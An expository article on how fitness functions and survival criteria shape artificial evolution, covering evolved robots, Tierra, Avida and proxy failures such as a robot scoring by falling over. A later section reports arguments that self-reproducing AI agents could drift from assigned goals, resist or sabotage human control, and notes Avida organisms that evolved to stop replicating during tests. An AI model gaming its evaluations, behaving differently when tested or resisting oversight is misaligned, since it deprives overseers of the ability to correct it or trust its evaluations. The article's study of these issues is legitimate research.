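# Specifying fitness and survival criteria in artificial environments, and matching them to real-world goals

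## How artificial evolution decides which agents reproduce

Artificial evolution is a family of computing methods modeled on biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidate designs, tests each one, copies some with small random changes, discards others, and repeats the process, often for a hundred generations or more. The idea is about as old as the computer. Engineers use it to create robots and software that would be hard to design by hand, and biologists use it to run evolution experiments that would take far too long with animals. An agent is a candidate that acts over time in its surroundings, such as a robot or a game player. An artificial environment is the simulated or otherwise constructed world where the program tests the agent.

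The results of artificial evolution depend on which agents get copied. The selection criterion is whatever actually determines this. The designer sets it up to serve an intended goal, which is something the agent should do outside the artificial environment. The criterion is only a proxy for that goal, and the two can diverge as early as the first generation.

### The evolutionary loop

An agent begins as a genome, a piece of data that encodes it. If a robot's body stays the same throughout, the genome may just list the connection strengths of a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Genomes can also describe bodies. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims described evolving simulated creatures built of blocks, whose genes were coded instructions for growth.

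The review *Evolutionary robotics* divides the testing of one agent into four steps. The program translates the genome into a robot or its controller, puts the robot in its environment, observes what it does for a while, and computes a number from those observations. That number is the agent's fitness, and the formula or test that produces it is the fitness function. For a small wheeled robot in a maze, the number might be the distance between the robot's final position and the exit.

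Next, the program picks parents. Sims typically ran 300 creatures at a time, kept the highest-scoring fifth, and gave each survivor offspring in proportion to its score. Selection strength describes how strict the rule for choosing parents is. Keeping 1 agent in 1,000 is stronger selection than keeping 1 in 10. The program then copies the parents' genomes with random changes (mutation), sometimes combining parts of two parents' genomes (crossover), and the offspring replace the agents that were removed. The loop stops after a fixed number of tests or when an agent reaches a quality threshold.

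A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures requires tens of thousands of trials, more than anyone has the patience to watch. The evaluator, whatever applies the criterion to each candidate, is therefore usually a program. Mutation does not depend on the designer's purpose, so information about that purpose reaches the next generation only through the choice of parents.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that evolution will occur "whenever and wherever three conditions are met": replication, variation and differential fitness. All three are easy to program. A program can replicate an agent by copying a data structure in memory, and introduce variation by randomly changing some of its elements. Differential fitness means that some variants leave more copies than others. The copies also have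 to resemble their parents, or a good result in one generation would make no difference to the next.

Whether evolution requires replication is debatable. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if none of its members reproduce, if evolution means any change in the mix of variants that results from how they fare in their environment. The question hardly matters for the loop above, because the programmer builds in the copying.

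Dennett's conditions require neither DNA nor a designer. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, look for these conditions in systems of AI agents. Software can replicate by starting new instances of itself. The new instances can inherit prompts, memories and code, and rewriting and fine-tuning these can introduce variation. Selection can come from benchmarks or market performance.

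### Breeding and natural selection in software

Differential fitness can arise in two ways, which Lehman and colleagues compare to artificial and natural selection in biology. In artificial selection, a horse breeder decides which horses to mate, hoping for faster or smaller ones. A fitness function automates that decision. The researcher specifies what counts as better, and the program breeds from whatever scores well. Most engineering work uses a fitness function.

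In the other kind of system, digital organisms compete for a scarce resource, such as processor time or storage space, and nobody scores them. Those that get enough of the resource copy themselves before they disappear. The conditions they must meet to stay in the environment and reproduce are their survival criterion. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution itself.

Avida, a platform for research on digital organisms, is a good example of the second kind, though it also shares features with the first. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started populations from a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Executing one instruction uses one unit of energy. Copying errors produce mutants, and those that gain energy faster also copy themselves faster. Organisms can gain extra energy by performing logic operations on 32-bit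 strings. The simplest operations double an organism's rate of energy gain, and the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree, multiplies it by 32.

In Avida, "fitness" instead means an organism's expected rate of replication. Lenski and colleagues calculate this rate by multiplying how efficiently the organism copies itself by the total reward it collects for logic operations. The result describes how fast a genotype should spread. It isn't used to choose parents, because the organisms copy themselves.

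Yet the researchers' preferences still entered through the table of rewards they wrote, instead of through a score. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under identical conditions. In 20 of those 23, the mutation that first produced it would have been harmful on balance if EQU had earned no reward, usually because it broke a simpler operation or slowed replication.

The 2018 paper *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* calls a process intrinsic if the system's own components and dynamics carry it out, and extrinsic if the programmer hard-codes it as a special mechanism. In every artificial system that existed at the time, some or most of the processes were extrinsic. "Breeding" and "natural selection" in software are best understood as the two ends of a scale.

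The same two ideas now appear in an argument about advanced AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had already questioned whether such a distinction is useful. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that the people who choose which AI systems to develop further are themselves competing, so competition drives most of their choices and few are based on what would be safest.

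The distinction between a fitness function and a survival criterion is useful to a designer working on a particular system. The designer can rewrite a fitness function between generations, but changing a survival criterion requires changing the world the agents live in.

### One generation of four walking robots

Suppose a company wants a legged robot that can carry a box across a warehouse. Lehman and colleagues mention an intuitive fitness function for a case like this, which is how far the robot walks before it falls. A program cannot detect walking directly, because the simulation contains only positions, speeds and forces. The engineer therefore has it compute the horizontal distance between the positions of the robot's centre of mass at the start and end of a ten-second trial.

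The first generation has four robots with different bodies and controllers. Each robot's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, and the next generation has four places to fill. The numbers are invented.

| Robot | What it does in the trial | Score (metres) | Expected offspring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Walks steadily on short legs | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| B | Limps | 0.4 | 0.53 |
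| C | Shuffles | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| D | Stands three metres tall, rigid, and falls forward | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Robot D wins by falling over, without ever taking a step. The fall moves its centre of mass from 1.5 metres above its foot to 1.5 metres along the floor. D is expected to produce half of the next generation.

If copying were exact, the average score would rise in one generation from 0.75 metres to about 1.09, a 45 per cent improvement. But the expected share of robots that walk at all, however badly, would drop from three in four to one in two, which an engineer looking only at the scores would miss.

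If copying is still exact and the population is large enough for luck to average out, each type's share after *t* rounds is proportional to its score raised to the power *t*. After three rounds, the falling column makes up 81 per cent of the population and the steady walker 17 per cent.

Mutation also puts the walker at a disadvantage. A random change that adds 30 centimetres to the column's height adds 15 centimetres to its score, with no other adjustment needed. A random change to a gait has to leave several joints in step with one another, and many such changes will make the robot stumble. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole, a way to satisfy the criterion without serving the goal, is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the experimenter wanted. Sims ran into this loophole when creatures selected for speed over land evolved to be tall and fall over.

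The program also copies whole genomes, so whatever else robot D's genome contains spreads along with its height. A trait can therefore become common in an evolved population without having raised fitness. Lenski and colleagues traced this process mutation by mutation. In the lineage they followed most closely, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful mutations may have spread because beneficial ones arose soon afterwards in the same genome.

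### Goal, criterion, selected behaviour and performance in use

Four things are easy to confuse in the warehouse example, and each needs its own name.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended goal | What the designer wants the evolved agent to do in real use | Carry a box across a warehouse on legs |
| Selection criterion | Whatever in fact decides which agents the program copies | Displacement of the centre of mass after ten seconds |
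| Selected behaviour | What the agents with the most offspring did to meet the criterion | Being tall and falling over |
| Performance in use | How well the agent serves the goal outside the artificial environment | It lies on the warehouse floor, 1.5 metres from where it started |

Displacement is a proxy objective here, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the intended goal. Social scientists knew about the problem with proxies well before roboticists did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and quoted by Steele in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. Campbell's law, from Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more it attracts corruption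 and distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

Steele adds that the regularity in Goodhart's law can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data. Similarly, distance covered is a decent measure of walking among robots that engineers have built to walk. But artificial evolution draws on a much larger set, every body the genome can encode, and some of those bodies have easier ways than walking to cover a metre and a half. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), more search under a wrongly specified target speeds up adaptation to that target but leaves the error unchanged.

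The selection criterion can also differ from the fitness function that the designer wrote. Sims simulated creatures in parallel on many processors and started each new generation before the slowest simulations had finished, so a creature that took long to simulate missed its turn to reproduce. Computing time, which was not part of the fitness functions for swimming or walking, therefore also affected which creatures reproduced, though the effect may have been small.

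Different behaviours can also satisfy the same criterion. When Sims selected creatures for walking speed, separate runs produced ones that shuffled, hopped, crept like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, not a measured rate. They chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which can show that the problem occurs in many kinds of project but not how often it occurs in a typical one.

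Solutions evolved in simulation usually do not work on the physical robot, according to *Evolutionary robotics*, and researchers call this loss of performance the reality gap. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out another difficulty. Even when humans control the breeding of AI systems, they will have to judge increasingly complex ones by their behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare, catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously once in 10,000 trials has a 99 per cent chance of passing a 100-trial test without failing, and any offspring that inherit the flaw unchanged have the same chance.

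## Choosing between a score set by the designer and survival in a shared world

The engineer in the warehouse example wrote a formula and let the program breed from whatever scored well. The alternative is to put the robots together in a simulated warehouse with a limited supply of electricity. A robot that charges its battery far enough makes a copy of itself, a robot whose battery runs flat disappears, and nobody computes a score. The designer has to make this choice first, because it determines whether the rest of the work goes into a formula or into the rules of a world.

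### Programs that compete for processor time and memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra is one of the best-known worlds without a score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treated processor time as the digital counterpart of energy and memory as that of living space. The organisms are short programs in a 60,000-instruction block of memory. Ray started with a single 80-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. After about 400,000 executed instructions, roughly 375 copies filled four-fifths of the memory, and competition began.

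A "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the processor. A "reaper" makes room by deleting the program at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back. A program moves towards the front when one of its instructions fails and towards the back when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions, so both age and errors bring a program closer to deletion. Each program can write only to its own memory and to a second block that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run any program's code. Random bit flips create variation. The system never compares a program's output with a desired result. A variant spreads if it copies itself faster than the reaper removes it.

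Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In the case Ray traced, one flipped bit in the ancestor made the label on its copying routine identical to the label marking the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and passed on only those 45, which did not include the copying routine. Its offspring were parasites. They could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of an intact program within a few hundred instructions, because Tierra searches the surrounding memory for the matching label when a program calls a routine. Under rules that favoured small programs, the parasites outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. The parasites' calls then failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

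More relationships evolved between the programs, and Ray had written no rule for any of them. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. When a parasite ran the copying code of a "hyper-parasite", the code loaded the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Next came 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and then 27-instruction cheaters that sat between those neighbours and captured the processor as it passed.

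### Paying for work in Avida

Tierra's programs only had to copy themselves, but Avida's organisms also earn energy for performing logic operations. In the reward table of Lenski and colleagues, each of the two simplest operations multiplies an organism's energy by 2, each operation in the next three pairs multiplies it by 4, 8 or 16 respectively, and EQU multiplies it by 32. An operation is rewarded only once in an organism's lifetime, and only if all 32 bits of the answer are correct. Because the rewards for different operations multiply together, an organism that performs all nine gets about 33.5 million times as much energy, relative to its length, as one that performs none.

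The organisms draw on a common supply, so everything a productive organism gains comes out of its competitors' share. They also share 3,600 cells. A newborn goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, chosen at random, and kills the occupant. A neighbour's offspring will probably kill an organism that copies itself slowly before it has produced many offspring of its own.

*Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms* gives the condition for a task to spread in Avida: the gain in speed must exceed the time the task takes. Suppose an organism needs *T* instructions to copy itself, and a new task adds *k* instructions but multiplies its speed by *m*. If the genome's length stays the same, the task pays when

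*m* / (*T* + *k*) > 1 / *T*, which simplifies to *k* < (*m* − 1)*T*.

The ancestor in the EQU experiments needed 189 instructions to make an offspring. With *T* = 189, an operation that doubles the energy supply is worth performing if it takes fewer than 189 extra instructions, and one that multiplies the supply by 32 is worth performing if it takes fewer than about 5,900.

In this way, a designer can make useful work a condition of reproduction. Strictly, idle organisms in Avida can still reproduce, but they lose the competition once others start to earn rewards. Banning them from reproducing would be risky because the ancestor can't perform any task, so it would leave no descendants to improve on it. Even without a ban, the designer has to reward early steps. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although those populations tried more genotypes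 on average than populations that could earn all nine rewards. When they withheld the rewards for one or two simpler tasks, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, so no particular stepping stone was essential.

A designer can also combine the two kinds of criterion more directly. In *Massively-concurrent Agent-based Evolutionary Computing (2015)*, each agent carries a candidate solution to an optimisation problem. Agents low on energy fight in pairs, and the one whose solution has the higher fitness value takes energy from the other. Agents die when they run out of energy and reproduce when they have enough, so their survival and reproduction depend on an ordinary fitness function.

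### Worlds where agents reproduce above an energy threshold

Many simulated worlds are simpler than Tierra or Avida. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants grow at random. Each agent has a neural network that controls it and stays fixed for life. An agent is born with 65 units of energy and loses 0.1 at every time step, plus another 1.0 whenever it acts. Eating a plant restores 20. An agent can spend 30 units to produce one offspring if it has at least 85 units and is 100 steps old, and if the population is below its maximum. It dies when its energy falls below zero.

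These numbers determine how competent an agent must be to survive and reproduce, without any score. An agent that does nothing survives for about 650 steps but never reaches 85 units, so it leaves no offspring. An agent that acts at every step starves after about 60 steps unless it eats, and it needs a plant roughly every 18 steps to break even.

Agents in this world could also give one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. The rules did not reward giving, and the giver lost energy. Parents still evolved to feed their own young. Offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of their parent's network, so infants that survive because their parents fed them also tend to inherit the tendency to feed offspring. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied how hard life was for infants, for example by halving the energy they got from food. Feeding was more common, and more selectively aimed at the agents'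 own offspring, in runs where it extended infants' lives more. However, the benefit of being fed accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding.

### Whether anyone chose the criterion

Ray presented Tierra as a world in which nobody had chosen what to select for. Ray says in *Tierra* that the only clearly defined fitness criterion imposed on the system is the ability to replicate, as in nature. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* quotes Ray as saying that, beyond the ancestor, nothing was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in" and the architecture of the computer. The 1991 paper explains that in most simulations the simulator does the copying, so it also determines what counts as fit. In Tierra the programs copy themselves, and their success depends on their surroundings, which include other evolving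 programs. Ray says they "invent their own fitness functions". The appearance of parasites supports this, because it changed which qualities helped a program.

A designer who predefines a world's physics and chemistry still has a lot of control over what survives there. Tierra's slicer sets the length of each program's turn in proportion to the program's size raised to a power that Ray chose, and this number did much of what a fitness function does. A power below one favours short programs, a power above one favours long ones, and a power of one favours neither. Runs that favoured small size filled up with small parasites. Runs that favoured large size usually produced steady growth to several hundred instructions, and in one run genomes passed 23,000 instructions.

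Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, adds that parasitism was possible only because Tierra's language let a program search for and run a neighbour's code. Many other conceivable interactions could not evolve because the language had no way to express them. Taylor also reports other researchers' argument that the programmer must always design some part of reproduction in advance. Taylor thinks how much must be designed depends on how the world represents the boundary between an organism and its environment.

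The table lists some of these choices. The last row comes from *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms (2023)*, which describes a simulation with another energy threshold.

| World | What allows reproduction | What causes death | Choices the designer made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra | Enough processor time and memory to finish a copy | The reaper, through age and errors | How processor time depends on length; access to neighbours' code |
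| Avida | Enough energy to finish a copy | A newborn takes the cell | Which operations earn energy, and how much |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | At least 85 units of energy, at age 100 or more | Energy below 0 | Cost of acting; value of food; where newborns appear |
| *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* | More than 10 units of energy | Energy below 0 | Parent and child split the parent's energy equally |

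Details like these can matter a lot. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues placed newborns at random instead of beside their parents, the relationship between the benefit of feeding and the amount of feeding weakened considerably. Preventing agents from recognising their own offspring weakened it less. Worlds also differ in how they account for energy. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, a parent loses 30 units and its offspring starts with 65, so every birth creates 35 units, whereas a birth in the last world in the table creates none.

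So Ray was right that nobody had specified the parasites, but the critics are also right that the designer had made them more likely to appear. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* allows for both points by describing adaptation in Avida as a response to an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, combined with an extrinsic one that the researcher provides. *A Self-Replication Basis for Designing Complex Agents (2018)* shows how small the difference between a survival criterion and a designer's score can be. Agents that follow a "replication rule" may copy themselves and the program removes the rest, so the survival criterion is in practice a pass mark.

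### The case for leaving out the score

Karimpanal (2020), in *Neuro-evolutionary Frameworks for Generalized Learning Agents*, argues that a hand-written fitness function makes agents less general, because they evolve to fit one objective, and that it often leads to behaviour the designer didn't want. A survival criterion is more relaxed because any agent that lives long enough to reproduce passes, including simple ones. A population could therefore accumulate many different skills, limited only by what is possible and useful in its environment. Karimpanal offers no experiment, and concedes that the process is slow. The design effort also moves from the fitness function to a simulation detailed enough to make the right skills useful, which Karimpanal expects to need a lot of computing power.

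Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, rank fitness functions from explicit to implicit by how many constraints a person has imposed, with energy thresholds near the implicit end. They argue that robots evolved under explicit functions can hardly display unexpected abilities, but one of their own examples complicates this. They evolved a small robot to pick up as many ping-pong balls as it could, though its sensors could barely tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot, which swept the object across several sensors and revealed what it was. Nobody expected that method, so a score can produce surprising ways to reach a fixed goal, whereas in Tierra and the feeding experiment the goals themselves were new.

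Lehman and colleagues report that Avida organisms found an unintended way to duplicate their whole genomes, through a detail of how the platform handled copying.

The results so far are weaker than the argument for relying on survival, though. Taylor found in 2014 that no virtual world had sustained a long-term drive towards diversity and complexity. Every run of Tierra, according to Taylor, eventually stopped producing anything but neutral variants. Taylor also counts Sims's contests between pairs of creatures, which used fitness functions, among the most impressive results in the field. Removing the score doesn't seem to be enough, and Taylor suspects that a rich environment with its own complex dynamics matters as well.

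### Reproduction need not serve anyone's purpose

The main objection to using a survival criterion for a practical purpose is that it selects for reproduction rather than the designer's goal. Ray cites the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own criteria would be useless for human purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours.

van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, develops this into an argument about agents that gather their own materials and energy and reproduce without human help. When an experimenter breeds robots for speed, they get faster. In a population that reproduces by itself, speed is only a means, and the agents can abandon it whenever something else brings more offspring. Their overall goal, fast reproduction, is independent of human goals and so, in van Hateren's view, probably not aligned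 with them. Such populations would also sometimes grow exponentially, waste resources and compete with people and other living things. Van Hateren considers these compelling reasons not to build them.

The danger from such agents would come from competition for energy, materials and space, not from their independence alone. Agents that reproduced on resources nobody else needed could have any goal without harming anyone. The conflict would be most severe outside a simulation.

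Van Hateren sees two difficulties with the obvious remedy of giving the agents a different goal. Each agent could carry an internal measure of how well it performs an assigned task, and change itself more when the measure is low. The first difficulty is that good performers still have to multiply, or they will die out like the rest, so either the task must lead to reproduction or people must control all the copying. The second is that the internal measure is part of the agent and can change like any other part. Unless something protects it from change, variants whose measure tracks reproduction will outbreed the others, and the assigned goal will turn into the goal of reproducing. Van Hateren expects this to happen faster in more intelligent agents, which revise their sub-goals within a single lifetime.

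Agents that ignore the assigned task can take over a population even if their reproductive advantage is modest. Suppose that agents that perform the task leave 10 per cent fewer offspring than agents that ignore it, and that one agent in 1,000 ignores it at the start. If the two groups don't otherwise differ, the ratio of agents that ignore the task to agents that perform it grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation, and those that ignore it are the majority after 66 generations.

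Avida avoids this particular drift because the platform controls the energy and gives enough of it for correct answers that the organisms that do the work also reproduce fastest. The arrangement has two weaknesses. It secures only what the platform checks, and evolution can find ways around the checks. Avida organisms once evolved to stop replicating during tests by Charles Ofria, one of the platform's creators. The arrangement also depends on the designer controlling the energy supply, and no one has such control over AI systems that compete in open markets.

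Van Hateren grants that animal husbandry shows people can keep self-reproducing creatures aligned with human goals by controlling how they reproduce. But he expects agents capable of symbolic reasoning to resist such control and perhaps sabotage it, and he thinks enforcing it would be unethical. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, goes further, arguing that nobody could control a superhuman intelligence inside an evolutionary process, because its drive to persist would override other concerns. Both arguments are theoretical. Menezes notes that existing systems for evolving programs had never escaped the constraints of their environments, and that people build those environments so that programs persist by solving a set problem.

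### What engineers and biologists need from the choice

An engineer who wants a robot to carry boxes should usually start with a score. Floreano and Urzelai point out that there is no way to derive a fitness function from a description of the desired behaviour, so engineers write one, try it and revise it. This trial and error is much harder in a survival world, where the criterion is spread across food values, the energy needed to stay alive and causes of death. A score also makes failure visible, whereas a population in a survival world may thrive because it has found an easy way to live that doesn't involve carrying boxes.

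Survival in a shared world becomes a more attractive criterion for an engineer when the agents have to cope with one another, or when the task breaks down into steps and agents can earn a resource for completing each one. Even then, the engineer needs something like Avida's table of rewards and has to keep control of the resource.

A biologist who studies evolution often needs to avoid a score set by the designer, because the score can assume the answer. If Taylor-Davies and colleagues had rewarded agents for feeding their young, the agents would have done so, and the researchers would have learned nothing about why parents feed their young. The engineer with the boxes would have to start again if the population died out, but Floreano and Urzelai observe that in artificial life even the extinction of a species can be an important result.

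## Deciding what the fitness function should measure

An engineer who has decided to score robots still has to choose what to measure. Measuring displacement of the centre of mass rewarded a column that fell over, but many other quantities also correlate with good walking, such as the rhythm of the legs or the time until a fall. Gabor's *Self-Adaptive Fitness in Evolutionary Processes* describes a fitness function as usually "somewhat correlated" with the designer's goal. The usefulness of a measure depends largely on where that correlation fails, which differs between kinds of measure.

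### Three scales for describing a score

Floreano and Urzelai place every fitness function on three scales. The first runs from functional terms, which measure the inner workings that cause a behaviour, to behavioural terms, which measure the effect. When Lewis and Fagg evolved a controller for a walking robot, they began by scoring the frequency and amplitude of the controller's oscillations, so they had to know beforehand what rhythm would make the legs walk. A behavioural term would instead measure how far the robot travels in a fixed time.

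A functional score produces behaviour closest to what the designer had in mind, as long as the body stays as the designer imagined it. If a wheel wears down and pulls a robot to one side, a score based only on the controller won't reflect the problem. Under a behavioural score, a controller that compensates for the bad wheel covers more ground and leaves more offspring, but a robot may also evolve to crawl instead of walking.

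The second scale, from external to internal, concerns who can take the measurement. A robot's battery level is internal because the robot can read it itself. Its exact distance from an obstacle is external because only an outside observer or a positioning device can measure it reliably. In a simulation, both are easy to compute because the program stores every position. On a physical robot, an external measure may require an overhead camera with tracking software, so an engineer who starts with an external score in simulation may be unable to compute it on hardware. Floreano and Urzelai also suspect that external scores require behaviour that looks right to an observer but is too difficult for the robot's sensors and controller.

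The third scale runs from explicit to implicit. Each extra term makes a score more explicit and steers evolution more firmly, but the designer has to decide how to weight the terms and whether to add or multiply them. More terms can also create more local optima, which are designs that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist.

Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

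*f*₁ = 2*a* + *b* × *d*

*f*₂ = *c* + *d*

*a* rewards the leg controller for oscillating at a prescribed frequency, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the current sent to the motors, and *d* is the reading from a bump sensor under the belly, which is highest when the belly is off the floor. The first score can produce an efficient gait if the prescribed frequency is right, but it may need a larger population and more generations. Somebody also has to measure the distance from outside. The second score works on many different robots without any knowledge of their mechanics, but it may well produce robots that dance on the spot.

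*f*₂ would be a poor choice for the warehouse, because neither of its terms measures whether the robot gets anywhere. But *f*₁ has a similar weakness. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a robot that swings its legs at the perfect frequency and goes nowhere scores two of the three available points.

### Speed, straightness and distance from walls

Multiplying the terms removes that weakness. The best-known example comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, who evolved a neural network to drive a real robot around a corridor without hitting the walls. The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 55 millimetres across with six infrared proximity sensors at one end and two at the other. Its score was the average over its trial of

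Φ = *V* (1 − √Δ*v*) (1 − *i*)

where all three variables run from 0 to 1. *V* is the average speed of the two wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their signed speeds, and *i* is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. The robot therefore scores well by going fast, going straight and keeping away from walls. The square root makes small deviations from a straight line expensive: a Δ*v* of 0.01 already costs a tenth of the score, and 0.04 costs a fifth.

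The table compares the product with a plain average of the same three factors. The values are invented, and *V* counts wheel speed in either direction.

| Robot | *V* | Δ*v* | *i* | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pushes against a wall, wheels turning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
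| Drives briskly and almost straight | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

If offspring were proportional to score, the robot that does the job would get only 10 per cent more offspring under the average than one that does nothing. Under the product, the three useless robots get none.

However, multiplying the terms gives unskilled robots very low scores. Most robots in the first generations spun in place, and the best ones drove straight at about 2 millimetres per second. The Khepera's top speed is 80 millimetres per second, so their *V* was about 0.025 and their score could not exceed that. This was still high enough for selection, because the program chose parents in proportion to rescaled scores and nearly all the other robots scored close to zero. Each generation of 80 robots took about 39 minutes. By the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smooth laps of the corridor and never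 touched a wall.

The formula had no separate term for two features of these robots. Their speed levelled off at 48 millimetres per second, even when Floreano and Mondada continued the run to 200 generations. The robot read its sensors only every 300 milliseconds, so at its top speed of 80 millimetres per second it would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, nearly half its own diameter, in a corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. The robots also evolved to drive with the six-sensor end in front, although the formula treats both directions alike. Robots that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.

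Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to explore while avoiding obstacles, but their fitness formula has no term for exploration. The corridor partly made up for this because it was a narrow loop, so a robot that drove fast and straight had to travel all the way round. In a large empty hall, a robot driving in a wide circle would score nearly as well but cover very little of the hall.

### How much the designer must already know

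Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort scores by how much knowledge of the solution the designer puts into them. Their main distinction is between terms for how a robot acts, which they call "behavioural", and terms for what it has accomplished, which they call "aggregate". Floreano and Urzelai use "behavioural" differently. They would apply it to distance walked, because distance is an effect, whereas Nelson and colleagues would call distance aggregate if it is the task, because it ignores the method. Nelson and colleagues class the corridor formula as behavioural, since it consists of motor speeds and sensor readings and doesn't measure whether the robot has got anywhere.

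The last column counts the projects in their survey's summary lists, which concentrate on work with real robots.

| Class of score | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Reproducing recorded inputs and outputs, for example a human operator's | Very high | Outside the survey's focus |
| Behavioural | Acting in a prescribed way, such as turning when a front sensor fires | High | 10 |
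| Functional incremental | A simple ability first, then harder ones as the score changes | Moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | A mixture of prescribed actions and results | Moderate | 24 |
| Environmental incremental | Success in surroundings that become more difficult | Moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | Success against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate | 2 |
| Aggregate | The final result only, such as objects brought to a nest | Very low | 10 |

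A designer can build prior knowledge into a score without noticing. If a robot has to find a lamp, a designer who gives it points for ending up closer to the lamp is assuming that closer is better, even though the score seems to describe only the result. That assumption is false in a building where the way to the lamp first leads in the opposite direction.

Nelson and colleagues prefer scores that build in little prior knowledge because their field wants robots to discover control strategies that people have not thought of. An engineer who already knows a good way to carry a box has no such reason to leave that knowledge out of the score. Nelson and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that behavioural and incremental scores mainly polish strategies a human designed, and so won't lead to highly complex behaviour. The evidence for this in 2008 was thin. The most complex evolved behaviours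 combined three or four simpler ones, and only four projects had reached this level. Three of them used scores with relatively little prior knowledge, and one used a score that favoured a known solution. Nelson and colleagues also point out that failed attempts mostly go unpublished.

Eight of the ten aggregate projects were about walking or other kinds of locomotion. This is probably because a robot with random settings usually moves a little, which is enough to earn a higher result-only score than not moving at all.

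### Predators that kept their distance

A fitness function for a robot predator can reward closeness to its prey, as Cliff and Miller's did in simulated chases. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, used time instead, partly because they had no way to know the exact distance between their physical robots.

Two Khepera robots, a predator and its prey, competed in a white-walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator could see the prey with a row of 64 light sensors. The prey had only proximity sensors, which detect another robot at about one centimetre, but it could drive twice as fast. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 control cycles, about 35 seconds. If they touched at cycle *t*, the prey scored *t*/500 and the predator 1 − *t*/500, and each robot's fitness was its average score over several opponents. The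 best fifth of each population reproduced.

On the physical robots, 20 predators and 20 prey evolved for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. The best predator of generation 13 turned on the spot and attacked only when the prey came within a certain range, which it judged from how fast the prey moved across its field of view. By generation 20 the best prey spun in place and dodged at the last moment. It no longer raced around, because a fast-moving prey often detected the predator too late. After a miss, the predator made a small circle and attacked again instead of following the prey, until it happened to hit the prey on one of its sides, where the wheels and motors leave no room for sensors.

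Floreano and colleagues then ran new simulations, again selecting on time but also calculating how each robot would have scored on distance. The two measures largely agreed for the prey, but the best predators scored very low on distance. Floreano and Urzelai, who describe the same comparison, mention predators that waited by a wall like a spider and others that attacked only when the prey was moving in a certain direction. Because the prey is faster, most strategies of staying close to it fail to catch it, and a good hunter spends most of the trial far away.

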